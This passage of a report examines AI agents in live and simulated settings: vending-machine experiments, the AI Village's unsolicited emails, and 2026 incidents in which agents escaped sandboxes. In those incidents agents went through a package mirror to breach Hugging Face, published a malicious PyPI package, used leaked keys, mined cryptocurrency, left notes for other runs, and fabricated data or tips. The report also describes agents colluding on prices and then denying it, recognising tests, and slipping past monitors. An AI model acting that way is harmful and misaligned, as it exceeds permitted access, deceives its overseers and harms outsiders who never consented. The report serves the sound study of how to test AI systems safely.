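| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |

Ability and willingness are hard to separate in these figures. GPT-5.5 never attempted the final stage, but it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attempt it where those obstacles are lower. Opus 4.8 reached the length limit on its record in 153 of 200 runs, and its rate might have been higher with a higher limit.

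### When a model suspects a test

A model can suspect that its surroundings are simulated or that someone is testing whether it behaves well, and either suspicion can distort the result. An agent that thinks the maintainer is imaginary may attack more readily than it would in real use, so the test overstates the danger. An agent that thinks it is being tested may hold back, so the test understates the danger.

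The second possibility makes the results of the newest Anthropic models hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a behavioural test in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards it identified this purpose in 45% of cases. The later models, which attacked rarely or never, raised the possibility much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the later models behave better or are only more likely to recognise a test.

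Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite measures to prevent this. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to make a simulation more convincing. The researchers gave the simulating model tools to calculate details it had been getting wrong. They also had it watch for signs that the agent had spotted an error, then go back and write a better reply. GPT-6 Astra still found real errors, and also claimed to find some that weren't there.

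More realism might change an agent's behaviour, but the available evidence doesn't show by how much. The 16 statements made it much clearer that the maintainer was real, but Mythos 5 kept attacking. Souly and colleagues tested an added instruction on GPT-6 Astra, using ten scenarios chosen because Astra had often misbehaved in them. The instruction stated that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, and the number of runs with unsanctioned actions fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. The two experiments used different models, so they don't prove that instructions generally matter more than realism. A more direct test would give the same agents the same task on both a live connection and a simulated one, but the live runs would expose outsiders to risk again.

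A live connection doesn't guarantee that a model will treat the situation as real either. In the July test the internet was real, but Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. When Järviniemi and colleagues later asked it about the maintainer, 90% of its answers cited a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that the maintainer was artificial, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, but they had no access to the training details.

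Models can also mistake real use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI, which found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal traffic. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore a weak reason to dismiss its behaviour. The researchers recommend counting bad behaviour in a simulated test as important evidence even when the model says it has recognised the simulation.

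That advice reduces the need for live tests, because a bad simulated result can be enough to delay a release. Live access is more useful after a good result, when the developer needs to know whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. But some of that doubt remains after a good live result if the model can mistake a live test for a simulation or suspect that its behaviour is being tested.

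### Ways to test without unwilling participants

A tester can use real systems that it owns. In July 2026, AISI described using leading models to look for faulty settings in its own research platform, which was a working system rather than a copy. Testing on a system like this is probably the best answer to the worry that ranges are too simple, provided that it has no open route to other people's systems.

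Other owners can also agree to take part. A company could let a tester try its identity checks, or a software project could agree to receive proposed changes from agents for six months without being told which changes were theirs. Maintainers who know about the arrangement may be more alert than usual, though this effect would lessen over a long period. A service can't consent for its users, so GitHub can allow a test on its site but can't agree on a maintainer's behalf to have an agent deceive that person.

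Simulated internets are useful for measuring willingness because testers can do many more runs. If a model attacks outsiders in 1% of runs, a test with 43 runs, the number that Mythos 5 had in July, has a 35% chance of producing at least one attack (1 − 0.99^43). Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 runs. AISI ran Mythos 5 through its simulated scenarios 500 times without exposing anybody, and that many runs would be very hard to justify on the live internet.

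Simulations can also produce surprises, because a language model can answer requests that nobody prepared for. Souly and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra took a wider range of actions in their simulation than the agents did in the July incident. But AISI built these scenarios after learning from the incident what to look for.

Testers can arrange these methods in layers, as software testers do, starting with a closed range and allowing a limited live connection only if an important question remains. If testers had followed this sequence in July, a 60% rate of attempted attacks in simulation would have been reason enough not to give Mythos 5 a live connection. AISI now says that it will require an active justification for internet access. It is also building finer network controls into its ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. These measures matter for closed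 tests too, because agents in other 2026 evaluations, including ExploitGym and environments from the testing company Irregular, reached outside systems when testers had not intended them to. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment when it needed several layers of defence.

### Questions that need outside contact

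Most tests of a model's abilities don't need to involve outsiders. Testers can learn whether a model can break into a network, pass an identity check or write a persuasive message by using systems they own and people who have agreed to take part.

It is harder this way to learn how people respond when they don't know a test is happening. The July test showed a little of this, and even a good consent arrangement slightly changes how people respond. It is also harder to learn what happens when many agents from different organisations meet on public sites, because no single tester controls all of them. A simulation can include other agents, but its builder has to guess how they would behave.

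Developers also can't fully determine in advance whether a model will behave as well in real use as it did in tests. They can study this without a live attack test by examining records of agents doing ordinary work, as OpenAI did with its internal traffic. Those records come from tasks that people wanted done anyway, as do those from experiments such as Project Vend, in which an agent ran a small shop. Such records contain few of the desperate situations that led to the July attacks, so a rare failure may not appear until many people are using the model.

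## Experiments that put agents to work in the real world

In a field experiment, researchers give an agent a job with real customers, money or correspondence to see how it behaves. They announce the experiment in advance, and people watch the agent and can step in. These experiments involve outsiders by design, unlike AISI's test of July 2026, which reached strangers because agents went outside their task.

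A benchmark lets testers compare models because the task and scoring rule are fixed and each attempt starts from the same state. In a field experiment, the job may change from week to week, and the organisers can't return customers to a starting state. A field experiment also differs from a product. A company sells a product to people who want the job done, whereas the organisers of a field experiment can learn a lot even if the agent does the job badly.

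The best-known example is a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents, ran the experiment with Anthropic after building a simulation of a very similar business. Of the available experiments, these two come closest to testing the same task both live and in simulation.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents in a simulated vending machine business. An agent starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, and has to order products by email, keep the machine stocked, set prices and collect the cash. It can search the web for real wholesalers, but a language model writes their replies. A second agent handles tasks that would require physical work.

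A formula replaces real customers. For each product, a language model sets a reference price, usual daily sales and an elasticity, which determines how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by 20%, from ten bottles a day to eight. The program then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds some random variation.

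Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, for up to 2,000 messages per run. The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who did the same task once in five hours. But Sonnet finished above its starting $500 in only three of its five runs, and its worst run ended at $476.

Bad runs usually began when the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of a supplier's stated delivery date, before the goods had arrived. A person would probably have checked again later. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed and, when the daily fee continued, wrote to the FBI to report the $2 charges as a crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave him one second to pay $30,926.50. Neither message reached anyone, because the correspondence was simulated.

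### Project Vend in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the office shop for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, named Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes and dealt over Slack with customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. Andon Labs staff restocked the shop and charged Claudius an hourly fee.

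The customers, products, payments and web searches in the experiment were real, but the email tool couldn't send real messages. When Claudius wrote to a wholesaler, Andon Labs received the message and replied as the wholesaler, without Claudius being aware of it. A message like the one to the FBI would therefore have reached only the organisers.

Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, and it refused requests for harmful items, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others joined in, it bought many metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account it had made up.

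Customers easily talked Claudius into discounts. When one pointed out that a 25% discount for employees made no sense if employees were 99% of the customers, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The strangest failure began on 31 March, when Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to email Anthropic's security team many times. Its notes then recorded an invented meeting at which security had explained everything as an April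 Fool's joke, and Claudius went back to normal.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode, but notes that the set-up was somewhat deceptive because Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. A single run can't show whether a more honest set-up would have prevented the episode.

### A newer model, more tools and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. By December 2025 the business had two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London, and few weeks still ended in a loss.

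Anthropic changed many things at once. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep records on its customers, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. New instructions made it look up prices and delivery times before answering a request, which led it to quote higher prices and longer waits. Anthropic counts this among the most useful changes. A second agent, Clothius, designed and sold branded clothing and other goods, many of them at a decent profit.

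A third agent, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. It also approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Anthropic suspects the business may have improved despite Seymour Cash. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence", until stricter prompts stopped them.

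Some of the mistakes could have had legal consequences. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius offered them a job as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

The results don't show which change made the shop profitable. The model, the instructions and the tools all changed, and Anthropic admits that there was no clean division between the phases. After several months, employees had also grown tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which would have helped its profits even if nothing else had improved.

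### The Wall Street Journal's machine

In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* put a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. Joanna Stern, the journalist who looked after it, describes the experiment in an article that To Vima republished. She received the deliveries and loaded the machine. She also recorded its contents, because it had no sensors.

The first version of Claudius, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, followed its rules while only a few people could talk to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the Slack channel. Over more than 140 messages, one persuaded Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it made everything free for a day. Another cited a made-up company rule, and all the prices dropped to zero again. Claudius also bought a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

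After a week, Anthropic brought in Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. This version refused special requests until a journalist produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's powers. The two agents discussed the document, accepted it, and made everything free again.

The newer version was doing well in Anthropic's offices around the time it failed in the newsroom. Its profits evidently depended on how hard people tried to cheat it. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, said the model also had fewer safeguards than the one ordinary users get, so the newsroom result may overstate how easily people could fool the released model.

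### What the live shop and the simulation each revealed

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | A formula | Mostly Anthropic employees |
| Suppliers | A language model | Andon Labs staff |
| Restocking | A second agent | Andon Labs staff |
| Runs | Five per model | One |
| Length | Usually 5 to 10 hours | About a month |

The live shop exposed a weakness that the original simulation couldn't show. In the simulation, a formula set how much customers bought at each price, so no customer could ask for a discount, tell a sad story or forge a document. Most of the expensive mistakes in the office and the newsroom started with a conversation. The simulation's designers might have anticipated haggling, but they would have been less likely to anticipate the Soviet vending machine episode.

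The simulation was better for finding out why agents fail. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have broken down in the newsroom because its context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, had filled up, but the newsroom experiment offered no way to check this. Backlund and Petersson had tested a similar explanation in the simulation. Across nine models, they compared the day an agent's memory filled with the day it stopped selling, and found a correlation of only 0.167. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled. They also reran one model with different amounts of memory, and the agents with more memory did worse. Those models are old, so this doesn't settle what happened to Claudius.

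Repeated runs also show how much luck is involved. In two of Sonnet's five simulated runs, the business failed to grow. The first phase of Project Vend was only one run, with a different model, and nobody knows whether a second month would have gone the same way.

In both versions, agents invented facts, reacted to small problems with extreme language and gave up on simple solutions. A developer could have learned about these faults from the simulation alone.

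Andon Labs used its experience with live machines to improve the simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. A formula still determines customers' purchases. In a 2026 talk, Petersson described turning the records of real shops and cafés into repeatable tests. This is probably the best use of a field experiment, because every later model can be tested for a failure that once surprised people.

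The simulation has since revealed behaviour that would be hard to study in a real shop. Futurism reported in February 2026 that, in a version where several agents compete, Claude organised a price-fixing cartel, sent competitors to expensive suppliers and later denied it. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later round in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished that round with the highest average balance, $11,182. In real shops, customers would have paid the inflated prices.

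The agents in the office gave too much away, while the ones in the later simulation exploited everyone they dealt with. These results don't show that simulation makes agents ruthless, because the simulated agents also used newer models and competed with each other. A fair comparison would give one model the same instructions in both settings. *AutoVend* (2026), a later simulation of a vending business, points out that it is hard to tell from a final balance why an agent succeeded, so the comparison would also need full records of what the agents did as well as their profits.

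### How much people helped

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) puts their total sales at more than $14,000, from over 500 users. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, although staff intervened regularly.

Some of those interventions prevented large losses. One agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and, during the same promotion, accepted an order for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1. The agent estimated that filling the promotion's orders would have cost about $493,000 and that they had brought in $40. After a customer asked whether this was viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for advice and ended up cancelling orders. In another case, people copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each. The order didn't go through because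 a person has to approve every purchase.

Because of this help, the sales figures overstate what the agents could have done alone, and the recorded losses understate how much they could have lost. An experimenter can partly correct for this by recording every intervention and what the agent was about to do, as Andon Labs did in these examples.

People at AI companies try to trick the agents several times a day, and Andon Labs accepts some loss of realism in exchange for free testing. The machines are therefore useful for discovering kinds of failure, but they are a poor measure of how often ordinary customers would encounter those failures.

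Field experiments could have a comparison group. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees without robotics experience to operate a robot dog, and gave only one team access to Claude Opus 4.1. That team did more and worked faster, according to *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), a report on a follow-up. Two teams are too few to separate Claude's effect from differences in skill. But the same approach would suit experiments with vending machines. For example, the same model could run machines in two similar offices, with an agent as chief executive in only one.

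### The AI Village

In the AI Village, agents have much more freedom than Claudius had. Sage, a non-profit, started it in April 2025 and publishes the results on its site, AI Digest. According to AI Digest's *Season 1 Recap*, four agents each had a computer with web access, and they shared a chat room with human visitors. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. They raised about $2,000 in 30 days.

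Sage has since changed the goal many times and added newer models. The agents run for several hours a day, and anyone can watch them online. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky argues that ordinary benchmarks show whether a model can solve a predefined problem, but not what it does with a computer, an internet connection and an open-ended goal.

In November 2025, the agents' goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. According to a summary on AI Digest, after 11 days they had spent most of their time on software faults and login problems, though they had also sent more than 120 marketing emails. A language model wrote the summary, and the site warns that it may contain errors.

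Newer models haven't clearly done better at raising money. On the project's first anniversary, the agents began a campaign for Doctors Without Borders. An early update from one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), reported $65 from two donors. In May 2026 the AI Village blog published "More capable AI, less money raised". The first campaign had the advantage of novelty and a chat room full of people, and the result of such an experiment depends heavily on its audience, so the drop doesn't show that the newer models are worse fundraisers.

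### Thank-you emails nobody had asked for

For the week of Christmas 2025, Sage told the agents to do random acts of kindness. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) records that they sent hundreds of thank-you emails to software developers and teachers. One went to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. He replied publicly that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry, and objected to the resources that AI companies consume. Guido van Rossum, who created the language Python, and the developer Dan Abramov also complained.

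Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's public records to reconstruct how an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Pike. The agent found his address by adding ".patch" to the URL of one of his GitHub commits, which displays the author's email. It then needed several sessions to compose and send the message in Gmail. The agents recorded it in their notes as the third completed act of the day.

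Over two weeks in the preceding months, four Claude agents had already written roughly 300 similar emails to charities and game journalists. Most contained factual errors or made-up information, and many never arrived because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

Willison objects more to Sage letting agents contact people without any human review than to the errors. He argues that a person should decide whether to take up a stranger's time. He also objects to signing the emails with the name of a Claude model, because some commenters blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

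Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied that agents need email accounts if researchers want to see them do real tasks such as running a shop or organising an event. He thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that Sage should have acted sooner. Sage told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email, and they began writing guidelines on consent and designing a service people could sign up for.

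An instruction is a weak safeguard. Mythos 5, as noted earlier, sometimes continued an attack despite being told not to. Removing the email accounts wouldn't have been enough either, because, as Willison notes, an agent with a browser and an open connection can register for a free account elsewhere.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent, Luna. KTVU reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders the shop didn't need. The shop's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, according to Fortune (2026), so a bad decision by Luna shouldn't cost them their wages.

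A café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, opened the same month. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by early May the café had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. These figures cover only the first weeks, when most new cafés are spending money on equipment and stock.

Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The staff put its odd purchases on a shelf for customers to see. Other mistakes affected people outside the café. According to Willison (2026), Mona often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. It also applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. It enclosed a sketch of the street, which it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back for revision. Willison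 considers this worse than the emails to Pike, because the suppliers and the police had to do extra work.

### Who agreed to take part

Anthropic's employees and the journalists knew that an agent ran the machine. They chose to talk to it, could stop at any time, and risked little more than a bad purchase. But they hadn't agreed to every mistake the agent might make. A customer who paid into the Venmo account it invented could have lost the money if the account had belonged to a stranger.

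Business Today (2026) reports that most of the café's customers don't realise that its manager, Mona, is an AI agent. They choose to buy a coffee and a person makes it, so this probably matters little unless one of Mona's mistakes affects the food. A sign at the door would solve most of the problem and cost almost nothing.

Employees have more to lose. Guaranteed pay protects Luna's staff from the worst outcome, but an agent still writes their schedule. They can at least learn this before accepting the job, and they are paid for it. Suppliers also earn money from the experiment, except when orders are cancelled. The police in Stockholm gain nothing but have to handle every application.

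The people who received the emails had the least choice about taking part. They hadn't visited the agents' website or bought anything, and they first heard of the experiment when the message arrived. Sage ran the project in public, and the email to Pike disclosed that an AI system had sent it. Neither amounts to consent, because an email has already interrupted its recipient by the time they read a notice at the bottom.

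Binksmith is probably right that each email took little of its recipient's time. If 300 people spent two minutes each, the total would be ten hours. But one of the organisers could have reviewed the emails in five hours, at one minute each, without using strangers' time. They could also have rejected the whole idea after reading the first few.

When researchers review an agent's messages and block one, they can't observe how the recipient would have reacted, but they can still learn what the agent tried to do. One of Andon Labs' agents, which was supposed to sell snacks, tried to email the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licences after a customer with an imaginary budget of $1 million asked it for new language-processing algorithms. A reviewer stopped the email, but Andon Labs still had an example of an agent going far beyond its job.

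## Harm to outside systems from live access

The AI Village's organisers intended their agents to contact strangers, but in most of the incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, the developer hadn't intended the agent to affect the outsiders it reached. In some, the developer didn't know that the agent had network access, so nobody was checking what it sent.

### What comes in and what goes out

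An agent's actions over a live connection mostly endanger people other than its developer. The agent can enter a system without permission, submit false information, upload somebody's private file, or overload a server with requests. The developer is mostly at risk from the material the agent retrieves, since a web page may contain hostile instructions, a package may contain malware, and a published answer can invalidate a test score or a training reward.

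Controls on traffic in one direction may do nothing about traffic in the other. Scanning downloads for malware doesn't stop an agent from submitting a form, and a firewall that blocks only incoming connections doesn't stop the agent from opening an outgoing one. While researchers at Alibaba were training an agent called ROME, the company's cloud firewall reported suspicious outgoing traffic from the training servers, and the researchers traced it to the agent. It had opened a connection to an outside computer and used some of the training processors to mine cryptocurrency, although neither was part of any task it had been given. Alibaba bore most of the cost because it owned the processors.

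Agents can also harm outside systems while searching for information. Before the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents found passwords and access keys that users had accidentally left on public pages, and used them to get into other people's accounts. The agents were looking for material about their test tasks, including solutions. OpenAI writes that most of the cheating it sees is finding answers on public websites or in a project's change history. This spoils only the test score, but an agent that expects to find the answer on a private server may try to break in.

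### Connections left open by mistake

Irregular builds cybersecurity tests for Anthropic in which Claude has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but some of the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations:

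- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It obtained passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- In one run, Claude Mythos 5 found set-up instructions naming a Python package that didn't exist, and published a malicious package under that name on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained that company's passwords and used them to get further into its systems.
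- In one run, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company had nothing to do with the test.

The six runs Anthropic found among 141,006 amount to about one in 23,500, but this is not a reliable rate. The review covered runs that might have had a connection, so the rate among runs that did have one could be much higher. The review also missed some runs with internet access, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training, and found no other case as serious. Dividing the seven known runs by 481 million would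 not give a useful rate either, because most of those records showed no sign of internet access.

The earlier break-even calculation tried $0.04 as the expected harm of a live episode. At the rough rate of one break-in per 23,500 runs, the expected harm exceeds $0.04 if the average break-in costs its victims more than $940 (23,500 × $0.04). A company that has to investigate an intrusion and replace its passwords will probably spend more than that. But these agents had instructions to attack something, and an agent that repairs software should break into other people's systems less often. Anthropic also points out that cyber tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles.

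Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, because Claude had been told it was offline and apparently took the real systems for part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual tool results from the PyPI run, without the rest of the record, and the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the system was real, Mythos 5 became more willing to admit that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

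Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model stopped, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record.

The models' reasoning was partly at fault, but Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended. Some types of monitoring would also have helped. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the PyPI case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

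### A package service that led to the internet

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no direct internet access, but OpenAI had deliberately allowed them to install packages. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the package service as the sandbox's only route to the internet.

"Packages only" was a reasonable idea because an agent could install what it needed from the internal mirror without a browser and without contacting the public registries itself.

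The weakness was the mirror server's own outside connection, which made the server an indirect path to the internet. The package software, Artifactory, also had previously unknown flaws that agents could exploit to make the server contact addresses unrelated to packages.

Many runs also used the same server with the same password. The server accepted files from agents, so they began leaving notes there for one another. OpenAI had separated the containers, but an agent in one run could still pass a password or a working method to an agent in another.

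Signs of trouble appeared two months before the breach. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, because the agent couldn't open the files without internet access. The agent tried to reach outside material through the package server and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded. In late June, agents in a cyber test gained administrator control of the server. This set off a security alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

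On 4 July, the agents' traffic made the server unavailable. If they had sent the same traffic to a small public registry, its other users might have lost service. OpenAI took the server offline, removed the shared password from new runs and restricted the requests that agents could make. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the public internet again on 8 July. OpenAI had blocked the routes it knew about, but the agents found another flaw in the large, complicated program that still separated them from the internet.

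Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, which serve its users. They also read passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. During the incident, they used an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing service. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach adds up Hugging Face's daily figures to get 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July.

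Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI linked the breach to its agents on 20 July. In Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

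The tasks gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. The cyber test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed in their notes, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked. Removing a connection can make this worse if the task still depends on something outside, as the spreadsheet task did.

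When OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to attack outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. This is encouraging for ordinary use, but it helps less with capability tests, which often run without such safeguards.

### Ordinary tasks on the open web

Cyber tests are unusual because they ask the agent to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases, in which Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached restricted data or got around the limits of its own web tool. Some of these cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

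Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* describes several incidents. Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's online tool for scientific analysis when the tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in the tool and used it to run commands on the university's server. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in and submitted an online form, despite instructions to stop before submitting it. In another run, a model sent a police department a tip containing invented information. The tip was marked as spam and not forwarded. Other models obtained data that the public normally has to pay for.

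OpenAI has disclosed similar behaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* describes a model that, while looking for revenue figures, tried access keys that other people had accidentally published on GitHub. One key worked, but the model still couldn't get the figures, so it made them up and claimed they came from the site the user had asked for. In other cases, agents uploaded files to public services without permission. One already had the data it needed and uploaded the file only to create a source that its browser could cite. Another uploaded a photograph to use an outside image search. A group of agents working on a spreadsheet couldn't open each other's files because of a faulty set-up, so they shared the spreadsheet through a public website.

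These uploads didn't damage anyone's server, but they could have exposed the files' contents. A search for hacking could easily miss them, because uploading files is normal on those sites. The agents were apparently using the sites to do what their own tools couldn't.

OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had also interfered with US government websites. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had already asked the company to explain breaches of Australian government sites. According to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, he spoke of "dozens" of cases in which agents had obtained information without authorisation. Anews doesn't explain what tasks the agents were doing, so it's hard to tell whether they needed to visit those sites.

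The tens of thousands of incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic include failed attempts, and some come from tests in which people were trying to make the models misbehave. Most aren't known to have harmed anyone outside the companies.

### How serious the cases were

Anthropic describes the October cases as having "minimal real-world impact" and as much less severe than its cyber incidents. This seems fair on the known facts. As far as Anthropic knows, none of the cases involved customer data, and a false tip that nobody acted on is much less harmful than stolen passwords. But the harm stayed small partly because the tip failed the recipient's spam check. If it had passed, an officer might have spent time on it, and if it had named a real person, that person could have faced questions.

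Anthropic doesn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. As a result, outsiders can't check how small the impact was.

Late disclosure can cause problems even when the damage is small. The January cyber incident became public in September, and two of the organisations in the July report hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them. A victim that learns of an intrusion months later may have already deleted the records it needs to investigate, and any stolen password may have stayed valid in the meantime.

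Some members of Congress take a harsher view of the cyber incidents than Anthropic does. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Casar, they call for hearings and a full investigation into Anthropic's culpability. Anthropic now calls the incidents serious, though it found no sign that Claude was pursuing any goal beyond its task. Whether Claude had another goal matters for predicting what a model may do next, but it makes little difference to a company whose database Claude entered.

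In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the Hugging Face breach to a test aircraft crashing on people who weren't passengers. The comparison exaggerates the physical danger but holds for consent. Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of OpenAI's test, and neither had the owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package.

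### Which permission would have prevented each case

The five permissions were running code, installing packages, reading the web, writing to outside services, and dealing with real people or money. The table suggests which one a developer could have withheld in each case, and how that would have limited the task.

| Case | Permission to withhold | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests with Irregular | Every outside connection | None, because the tests didn't need one |
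| Hugging Face breach | Installing packages through a connected server | Any package missing from an offline snapshot |
| Submitted forms, including the police tip | Writing to outside services | Evidence that the real site accepts the form |
| Commands on the university's server | Writing to outside services | The analysis tool, unless the developer can run a copy |
| Fee-restricted data and published access keys | Reading the web beyond approved sites | Useful sources that aren't on the list |
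| Files uploaded to public services | Writing to outside services | Little or nothing |

None of these cases required the developer to stop the agent from running code. The main drawbacks come from losing access to packages, web pages and outside tools.

Anthropic had already meant to withhold every connection in the Irregular tests, so a stricter written policy would have changed nothing, and someone needed to check that the machines had no outside access. Before each run, a tester can try to contact an outside address from inside the sandbox and refuse to start the run if the attempt succeeds. Clear instructions about which systems were in scope might also have helped, especially with Opus 4.7, but only as a second layer of protection.

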